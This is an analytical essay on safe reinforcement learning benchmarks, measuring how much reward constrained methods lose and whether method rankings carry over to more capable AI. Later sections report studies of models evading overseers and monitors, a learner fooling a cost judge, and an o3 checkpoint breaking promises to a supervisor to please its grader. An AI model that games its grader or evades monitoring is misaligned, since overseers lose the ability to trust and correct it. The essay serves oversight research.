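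A stricter limit can't raise the best achievable reward, because an agent under the looser limit could always follow the stricter one. PPO-Lagrangian must therefore have missed much of the reward available under the looser limit. PPOCost's result on the normal version of the same level confirms this. It earned 238 with a cost of only 0.69, while unconstrained PPO earned 243. An agent can stay safe on that level with almost no loss of reward, but PPO-Lagrangian earned 40% less than PPO.

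### Separating the environment's share of the loss from the learner's

If a safe method earns R at limit d, its loss has two parts:

U − R = [U − V(d)] + [V(d) − R]

The first bracket is the reward that any safe agent must give up in that environment. The second is the particular learner's shortfall. Nobody knows V(d) on these benchmarks, but it is at least as high as the reward of any policy within the limit. If one safe method earns 60 and another earns 100, at least 40 of the first method's loss was avoidable.

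Reach is a good task for this comparison, because its levels differ in the number of flat hazards, which don't block the robot arm, and PPO earns about 205 at each of them. The next table shows the retained reward of five safe methods, with the cost in brackets and a limit of 25:

| Method | 4 hazards | 7 hazards | 10 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 49% (23.9) | 33% (24.9) | 9% (23.1) |
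| PPOPID | 43% (23.4) | 64% (26.1) | 21% (23.6) |
| P3O | 48% (24.6) | 68% (24.7) | 23% (20.8) |
| CRPO | 53% (21.3) | 92% (23.0) | 68% (25.0) |
| FOCOPS | 73% (24.6) | 87% (24.6) | 61% (24.2) |

PPO-Lagrangian loses half of PPO's reward with 4 hazards and over 90% with 10, but safety doesn't require losing that much with 10 hazards. FOCOPS stays within the limit there and retains 61% of PPO's reward. PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 188 lower than PPO's, and comparison with FOCOPS shows that at least 107 of that loss, or 57%, was avoidable. With 7 hazards, comparison with CRPO shows that at least 88% of PPO-Lagrangian's loss was avoidable.

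PPO-Lagrangian's final policy isn't too cautious, either. With 10 hazards, its arm touches them almost as much as FOCOPS's does (a cost of 23.1 against 24.2), but it is much worse at reaching the target and earns about a seventh of the reward. An overshooting multiplier may have interfered with learning earlier in training.

Better training settings recover much of the lost reward even when the hazards stay the same. In shorter runs with 4 hazards, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 38 to 117 when Tomilin and colleagues quadrupled the bonus for random actions, and to 109 when they lowered the clip from 0.3 to 0.1. The cost stayed around 24 in both cases. In another set of runs, raising the multiplier's learning rate reduced the reward from 57 to 51 and then 41. So the lost reward on this task seems to come more from ordinary learning problems, such as too little exploration, than from a slow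 multiplier.

Four of the five methods retain more reward with 7 hazards than with 4, which the environment can't explain. Removing flat hazards can't lower the best safe reward, since an agent could act as if the missing hazards were still there. CRPO earned 187 with 7 hazards, so an agent should be able to earn at least that much with 4, where FOCOPS earned only 149. The level 1 results probably come from later runs with changed software, so the comparison between 7 and 10 hazards is more reliable.

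Between those two levels, the highest share of reward retained by any method within the cost limit falls from 92% to 61%, or to 68% if CRPO's cost of 25.0 counts as safe. All five methods lose reward. This is some evidence that staying safe with 10 hazards requires giving up more reward, although the crowded version may instead have been harder for all the methods to learn.

The environment probably accounts for more of the loss on CRAX's Circle task. PPO earns about 127 at every level, while the best safe method retains 90% of that at level 1, 69% at level 2 and 45% at level 3. At level 3, PPO-Lagrangian earns 53.5 and the best method within the limit earns 57.7, so only about 6% of PPO-Lagrangian's loss relative to PPO is demonstrably avoidable.

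A safe robot also earns less at level 3 because of the task's geometry. The robot earns the most by circling at a target radius, but at level 3 that takes it outside the boundary, so a safe robot has to drive a tighter circle. The boundary moves in by only 7% between levels 2 and 3, though, while the best safe reward falls by 35%. The second hazard may explain some of that drop, but the methods probably also have room to improve.

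### The same hazards with different training

Another way to find avoidable losses is to keep the level fixed and change how the agent learns. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues tested a curriculum, which is a sequence of tasks that starts easy and gets harder. They trained PPOPID for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn and compared it with an agent that spent all 300 million steps on level 3. On Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones, the curriculum nearly tripled the reward on level 3:

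| Agent on level 3 of Remedy Rush | Reward | Cost (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|
| PPOPID, 300 million steps on level 3 | 6.65 | 3.89 |
| PPOPID, 500 million steps on level 3 | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| PPOPID, 100 million steps on each level | 18.82 | 4.90 |
| Human player | 36.91 | 4.22 |
| PPO, no limit | 53.16 | 68.27 |

The agent trained with the curriculum also beat the main experiment's agent, which had trained on level 3 for 500 million steps. All three PPOPID agents faced the same harmful items under the same limit, so at least 12 points of the first agent's loss came from how it was trained.

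Part of the difference came from how the agents had learned to handle darkness. The lights go out at intervals on level 3, and the agent trained only on that level learned to move while they were on. The other agent had learned on an easier level to look for night-vision goggles, and it kept doing so on level 3.

The human player's score shows that much more reward was available than even the curriculum obtained. Between levels 1 and 3, PPOPID's retained reward fell from 75% to 25%, while the human's fell from 101%, with a cost slightly over the limit, to 69%. The human's result shows that safety has to take away at most about a third of the reward at level 3, whereas PPOPID lost three quarters. The human had the game's full set of controls and PPOPID had a simplified set, but PPO-Lagrangian did worse with the full set, so it isn't an obvious advantage for a learner.

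On Collateral Damage, the curriculum raised PPOPID's reward by a third, from 11.46 to 15.32, and the cost was just over the limit of 5 both with and without it. Tomilin and colleagues chose these two tasks because PPOPID's scores differed a lot between levels, so the gains are probably larger than on a typical task.

CRAX's results are more mixed. Tomilin and colleagues again split the training equally between the levels. They also tried transfer, in which unconstrained PPO trains on level 3 for half of the steps and a safe method then continues from PPO's policy for the other half. They compared both with ordinary training on level 3 for four tasks:

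| Task | Curriculum | Transfer from PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reach | Helps every method except PPOPID | Every method except FOCOPS breaks the limit |
| Pathway | Helps | Helps |
| Height | Helps | No improvement |

On Pathway, where a two-legged robot steps around hazards, agents that trained only on level 3 were overly cautious and stayed well below the cost limit. Those that started from PPO's policy already knew how to walk and made better use of it. On Reach, most agents that started from PPO's policy couldn't unlearn their unsafe habits in the time available.

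A curriculum that helps proves that some of the loss was avoidable, but if it doesn't help, the loss may be unavoidable or the curriculum may be the wrong remedy. On Goal, the curriculum is more likely to be the wrong remedy, at least for the Lagrangian methods. P3O earned far more than they did at level 3 while staying within the limit, even if its suspiciously high score is halved.

Changing the learning algorithm can also shift the measured trade-off. *SHAPO* (2026) modifies the policy updates of four existing methods and compares each with its original version. On level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Button tasks, the modified methods achieved better combinations of reward and training cost. The hazards were the same, so the original methods can't have reached the best trade-off the environment allows.

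Retained reward can also mislead because PPO may learn a policy far from the best unconstrained one. On level 3 of HASARD's Armament Burden, PPO earned 1.99 with a cost of 118, while the human player earned 9.00 with a cost of 31, within the limit of 50. PPOPID's retained reward of 140% on that level reflects PPO's poor performance, so PPO's score can't be used to work out how much reward is lost to safety there.

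### Whether the unit price rises

The total reward lost to safety probably rises with hazards, though by much less than the results of the weaker methods suggest. There is less evidence on how much reward is lost for each further unit of safety, but PPOCost offers an indirect way to measure it. PPOCost penalizes the agent by a fixed weight w per unit of cost, so the agent should keep taking risks until the extra reward per unit of cost, which is the slope of the trade-off curve, falls to w. The slope at the cost limit of 25 is therefore at most w if the agent stops below the limit, and at least w if it stops above it.

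On five of CRAX's eight tasks (Goal, Reach, Lift, Circle and Height), PPOCost's cost is below the limit of 25 at level 1 and above it at level 3, with the same weight on cost throughout. If PPOCost found the best policy for that weight, the reward lost per unit of cost reduction at the limit rose on all five tasks, whereas it fell in the example with an unchanging detour. On Goal and Reach, where the higher levels have more hazards, a likely explanation is that the safe routes got worse faster than the shortcuts got more dangerous. On Height, the limit doesn't bind at level 1, so the loss per unit starts at zero.

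However, PPOCost may not find the best policy for its weight. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues tried several weights on level 1 of Remedy Rush. With a weight of 1, the agent earned a reward of 18.30 at a cost of 6.03. With a weight of 2, it earned no reward at a cost of 0.03, apparently because it had learned to do nothing. If training used the same units as the published scores, the first agent's policy would have been better even at a weight of 2, where it scores 18.30 − 2 × 6.03 = 6.24. Also, PPOCost was safe on only four CRAX tasks in the earlier version of the level 1 results, so there may be fewer than five real crossings.

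Dividing the reward that a method gives up relative to PPO by the cost that it avoids gives a rough average of the reward lost per unit of safety. On Reach, between 7 and 10 hazards, this average rises from 0.53 to 0.99 for FOCOPS but falls from 2.8 to 2.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS is closer to the best safe policy, so its rise is better evidence about the environment. But the average covers the whole distance from PPO's cost down to the limit, whereas the right multiplier is determined by the slope at the limit.

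Researchers could measure that slope by repeating Spoor and colleagues' experiment on Reach with 4, 7 and 10 hazards. They would need to use several well-tuned methods and keep the highest reward at each cost, because a curve from PPO-Lagrangian alone would again mix the reward lost to safety with the reward lost because that method has trouble learning the task.

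## What the results imply for more capable AI systems

A safety method that copes well as simulated tasks get harder may not cope well as AI systems get more capable. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that every paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm carries an implicit promise that the improvement will transfer to some other problem, which the paper usually leaves unnamed. Vinitsky calls this the hidden challenge problem, and it is the reason readers care about benchmark scores. For readers who worry about advanced AI, the hidden problem is how to keep a system safe when it is far more capable than a simulated robot.

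### Harder worlds and stronger learners

Raising the difficulty level makes the environment harder without changing the learner, whereas a more capable system is a stronger learner that gets more reward from the same environment. Developers usually give more capable systems harder tasks too, so the learner and the environment change together.

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker learner | Level 1 of the main benchmarks | Levels 2 and 3 of the same benchmarks |
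| Stronger learner | A few level 1 tasks, with a learner that plans ahead | One level 2 task, without the usual methods for comparison |

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from weak learners, but a forecast about advanced AI needs results from strong learners on hard tasks. Results from other combinations of learner and task don't determine these. Suppose method A beats method B by 60 to 50 with a weak learner on an easy task, by 40 to 30 with a weak learner on a hard task, and by 90 to 80 with a strong learner on an easy task. B could still beat A with a strong learner on a hard task. For example, if B works by predicting hazards, it may only help when there are many hazards and the learner predicts them well.

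The two changes may cancel out when the task is steering around obstacles. A strong learner in a crowded arena may find the hazards about as hard to avoid as a weak learner does in a sparse one, in which case the easy-level ranking would be a good guide. This is less plausible for anything that only a strong learner can do, such as finding a flaw in how the benchmark counts cost.

The benchmarks include some comparisons in which the learner is slightly stronger. On CRAX's Push task, for example, better tuning of the base learner erased most of the differences between the PPO-based methods.

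### SafeDreamer

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) took a much larger step in *SafeDreamer*. The methods in the main benchmarks are model-free, so they learn by trial and error which actions work. SafeDreamer first learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next and how much reward and cost it will receive. The agent can then try out actions inside this model. SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, a general-purpose learner that ignores cost and so serves as the unconstrained baseline.

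Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with five model-free methods (CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and two versions of Sauté) on the level 1 Goal task, using sensor readings from the Point and Car robots. The model-free methods had a cost limit of 2 instead of the usual 25. They reduced their costs but struggled to earn reward. SafeDreamer earned more reward and had lower costs.

The SafeDreamer results are good evidence that a stronger learner can give up less reward to stay safe. But we can learn little from them about how the usual methods rank, because SafeDreamer replaces the whole agent. Nobody gave CPO and PPO-Lagrangian the same world model and compared them.

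A Lagrangian multiplier can work near zero cost when the agent predicts danger well, which overturns a conclusion drawn from weaker learners. With a cost limit of zero, Yang and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian agents almost never got the box to the goal on Push. A Lagrangian version of SafeDreamer, using camera images, matched DreamerV3's reward on the Point robot's level 1 Push task with almost no cost. The set-ups differ, and SafeDreamer's cost limit on the camera tasks was 2, but the earlier failure seems to have come at least partly from the learner.

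On two racing tasks, SafeDreamer kept most of the unconstrained reward:

| Task | DreamerV3, no limit | SafeDreamer | Retained reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing: drive without skidding | 775.1 (cost 580.1) | 763.1 (cost 0.04) | 98% |
| FormulaOne, level 1: avoid barriers and fences | 32.2 (cost 56.4) | 25.3 (cost 0.4) | 79% |

DreamerV3's high costs show that a stronger learner isn't necessarily safer. But when Huang and colleagues weakened SafeDreamer's world model by no longer training it to reconstruct what the agent sees, the agent's cost stopped falling. SafeDreamer's safety therefore depended on the quality of its world model's predictions as well as on the constraint.

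SafeDreamer also comes in three versions that share a world model, which makes them a small comparison of safety mechanisms in a stronger learner:

- OSRP imagines hundreds of action sequences at every decision, each 15 steps long. If enough of them look safe, it picks from the safe ones with the most reward, and otherwise it looks for the lowest cost.
- OSRP-Lag plans in the same way but also subtracts a multiple of the predicted long-term cost when it compares safe sequences.
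- BSRP-Lag uses imagined episodes to train an ordinary policy with a Lagrangian penalty, so it doesn't have to plan while it acts.

Changing the task reordered the methods even with a stronger learner, as it did with weaker ones. On Button at level 1, where obstacles move, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag. On Push, also at level 1, the best strategy is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box. BSRP-Lag found this strategy, while the two planning versions had difficulty.

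The only level 2 task was Point's Goal task. On that task, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP, but Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer only with other model-based methods. The bottom right cell of the grid therefore has some scores but no ranking of the methods that the other benchmarks tested.

### What would remain of the ranking with a perfect learner

In theory, if learners improved until they always found the best policy for their objective, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, CPO, and P3O with a large enough penalty would tie on reward. Each would earn the highest reward possible within the safety limit.

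Much of the present ranking therefore reflects how well each safety mechanism works with an imperfect learner. On Reach with ten hazards, for instance, more than half of PPO-Lagrangian's loss of reward was avoidable. A stronger learner might recover that reward without any change to the safety mechanism.

The methods would still have different objectives. Sauté would still earn less reward because it limits the cost of every episode, and PPOCost's penalty would still not depend on the limit.

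A fixed penalty can become either safer or less safe as the learner improves. For example, a robot with a cost limit of 2 and a penalty weight of 1 might earn 4 on a detour with no hazards, or 10 on a shortcut that crosses 4 hazards. The shortcut is still worth 6 after the penalty, so the robot takes it and breaks the limit. If a stronger learner finds a detour worth 8, it will take the detour and stay within the limit. But if it also finds a way to earn 14 on the shortcut, the shortcut is worth 10 after the penalty, and the robot breaks the limit again. A fixed penalty therefore still needs resetting for stronger learners, but results from weaker ones don't show whether it will be too weak or too strong.

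Adaptive methods avoid this problem as long as costs are counted correctly. The benchmarks can do this because the simulator tracks the position of every hazard. Huang and colleagues note that researchers now use safe reinforcement learning, including PPO-Lagrangian, to align language models. No simulator can count harmful answers exactly, so a person or another model has to judge them, and a capable learner may find answers that fool the judge.

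Suppose the limit is 25 and the true cost is 60, but the agent has found behaviour that the judge scores as 20. With K = 0.1, an accurate score would raise PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier by 3.5 at the next update. The false score lowers it by 0.5, so the penalty weakens while the agent does more than twice the permitted harm. PPOPID, P3O and CRPO would fail in similar ways because they also respond to the measured cost. Adding hazards to a simulated floor can't reveal this weakness.

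### Gradual progress or a sudden break

People who expect safety methods to improve step by step argue that researchers can learn a lot from existing systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the relevant skills. They found that people who tackled difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone or than they did without help. Bowman and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that the problem is "tractable to study with present models".

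The opposing view is that a method can work on every system up to some point and then fail when a new ability appears. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists as a limitation that "Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". If that happens, a ranking of methods on weaker systems could stop being informative with little warning.

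Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned the step-by-step idea into a calculation. They set up contests between an overseer and a model that tries to evade oversight, and gave models separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

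A weak but trusted model could supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a target model that is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. It assumes that each point of general ability adds one point of skill, whether the model is the overseer or the target.

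| Overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |

Smaller steps between generations of AI help only if the task already favours the overseer, and even then too many steps add too many chances to fail. The case for gradual progress therefore depends on both small steps and forms of oversight in which the overseer has the easier job.

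Engels and colleagues then estimated success rates for four kinds of contest at the same 400-point gap, choosing the best number of steps for each:

| Contest | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate: a judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia: a group tries to identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for hidden faults in a program | 10.0% |
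| Wargames: a monitor tries to contain an AI in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's first place means little, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. Similarly, P3O ranked first on level 3 of Lift without achieving anything.

Of the language-model evidence here, the study by Engels and colleagues comes closest to comparing safety methods as capability grows. But it tested each kind of oversight on a different task, so its ranking reflects differences between the tasks as well as the methods. The researchers also didn't run the chains of supervision. They estimated the success rates by extrapolating from fitted lines. And the models evaded oversight because a prompt told them to.

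The fitted lines show how a ranking could reverse. In Backdoor Code, the overseer starts with an advantage, but the other side gains more from each increase in general ability. In the other three contests, the overseer gains more. A hypothetical example compares two forms of oversight, X and Y, between equally capable models. In X, the overseer starts 200 points ahead and loses half a point of that lead for every point of general ability that both sides gain. In Y, the two sides start level, and the overseer gains a quarter of a point for every point of general ability. X is safer at first (76% against 50%), so tests on weak models alone would favour it, but after 400 points of progress Y is safer (64% against 50%).

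When Engels and colleagues looked only at programs with a working hidden fault, more capable models were no better at getting the fault past the reviewer. They did better overall because their programs worked more often. Oversight can therefore succeed less often because models are more competent at the task, even if they are no better at deception.

Both sides can use these results. The fairly regular relationship between general ability and skill at oversight supports the gradual view, because a regular trend lets researchers anticipate problems. But Engels and colleagues' model includes a threshold below which greater general ability doesn't improve a system's performance at a task. In Wargames, more capable models have so far been hardly any better at evading the monitor. That could mean that extra ability doesn't help, or that no tested model had reached the threshold.

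### Larger models and harder questions

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, varied both the strength of the model and the difficulty of the task. They asked whether AI systems fail consistently, as they would if they pursued a wrong goal, or unpredictably. They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

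Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model can improve and still become more incoherent. If its bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, total error drops from 0.20 to 0.08 while error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

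Hägele and colleagues compared open Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on a test of general knowledge. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although that trend was noisy.

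The effect of a stronger model depended on how hard the task was. This kind of interaction makes the bottom right cell of the grid difficult to predict from the other three. Larger models failed more consistently on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, so testing only easy questions would have led to the wrong prediction.

The study tracks one property of errors and doesn't rank safety methods, but it does suggest how a ranking could change. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias alone. Consider two models with a total error of 0.08. If 0.06 of it is variance, averaging four answers cuts the error to 0.035. If only 0.02 is variance, the error falls just to 0.065. Averaging could therefore beat a remedy for bias on one model and lose to it on another. (It is also hard to use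 for actions in the real world, since an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.)

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would matter for limits on average cost, since a policy can meet them and still have a few very bad episodes. But their tasks had well-defined right answers. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias from the faulty objective could dominate as models improve.

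### Learning what the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model learns to aim at the reward process itself. It compared copies of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues gave copies of the same checkpoint opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only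 by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it, with about 300 attempts per figure:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
| Late | 9% | 87% | 78 points |

A test that used only the first belief would rank the late checkpoint as more honest. The order reverses with the second belief, even though the task is no harder, because the later model's behaviour depended much more on what it believed would earn a reward.

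The size of the effect is uncertain. The invented documents often mention honesty, and with the early checkpoint both sets reduced the number of broken promises. Across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the late checkpoint also followed the grader's preference more often on average, but the trend's strength varied between them.

Højmark and colleagues track one behaviour during training and don't compare safety methods, but their results raise a problem for such comparisons. If a model learns what its evaluators look for, a safety method can score well by teaching the model to recognise the evaluation. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from earlier work that one form of alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The method that scores best on a weak model could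 therefore lose its advantage on a stronger one, even on the same test.

The results give some support to both sides of the question of whether change is sudden. The tendency grew during training, so researchers could measure it before the run ended. But an ordinary test of honesty could have missed it or suggested the opposite, so smooth growth would warn only researchers who measured the right thing.

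Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If so, adding more kinds of tasks could make a model both more capable and more inclined to please its grader. The framework doesn't rank safety methods, but researchers could use it to predict which methods will lose their effect as training continues, and then test those predictions.

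### When safety depends on limited ability

A system can also appear safe because it can't yet do much harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The reviewers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

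The reviewers' evidence was also limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

On CRAX's Pathway task, robots trained with FOCOPS probably stayed safe only because they soon fell over. Robots that walk better may not stay as safe. Similarly, a low risk estimate that depends on a model's limited capability has to be redone for each stronger model. The review assesses overall risk, so it can't show which safety method would remain most effective as models become more capable.

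### How to use an easy-level ranking in a forecast

A forecaster can turn Kendall's tau into a more practical number. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + tau)/2. These are the figures for rankings by reward:

| What changes | Average tau | Pairs that keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to level 2, offline methods in DSRL | 0.65 | 83% |
| Level 1 to level 3, HASARD | 0.60 | 80% |
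| Level 1 to level 3, CRAX | 0.36 | 68% |
| One robot to another, DSRL | 0.46 | 73% |
| One task to another, DSRL | 0.13 | 57% |

If one method earns more reward than another at an easy level of a task, there is perhaps a 70% to 80% chance that it also does so at a harder level. The chance is lower if their easy-level scores are close. The overall winner is harder to predict. On CRAX, only two of eight tasks had the same winner at levels 1 and 3.

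When several things change at once, the taus multiply if each change reorders the methods independently. Changing both the task and the level in DSRL would give 0.13 × 0.65, or about 0.08, so 54% of pairs would keep their order. A much more capable AI system involves a new task, a new level of difficulty and a new learner. For two adaptive methods such as P3O and PPO-Lagrangian, a sensible estimate of the chance that the one that did better on the easy task will still do better is therefore between 50% and 55%, close to the 50% one would estimate without the ranking.

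Claims about how these methods work deserve more confidence than claims about how they rank. A fixed penalty chosen on an easy task will probably be wrong for a different task or a stronger learner. Adaptive penalties will probably stay closer than fixed ones to the limit on measured cost, and 75% to 80% confidence in that seems reasonable. Confidence about real harm should be lower, because no benchmark here tests what these methods do when the learner can manipulate the cost measurement.

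The most useful new experiment would train the same seven safety methods with both a weak and a strong learner, such as PPO and a world-model agent, each at levels 1 and 3 of several tasks, with repeated batches of seeds as a control. If the ranking with the weak learner at level 1 matched the ranking with the strong learner at level 3 about as well as two batches of the same experiment match each other, the estimate for a pair of methods should rise well above 55%. If the strong learner made the scores of all the adaptive methods nearly equal, as theory predicts for a perfect learner, the choice between them would matter less, and researchers could concentrate on how to measure cost.

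A similar experiment on language models could start from Højmark and colleagues' two checkpoints. Researchers would apply several kinds of safety training to both and measure how much each kind narrows the gap between the two beliefs about the grader. If the same training worked best on both checkpoints, that would be direct evidence that a ranking can hold as capability increases. A method that improved the late checkpoint's ordinary honesty score but left the gap at 78 points should count as a failure, however well it had worked on the early checkpoint.
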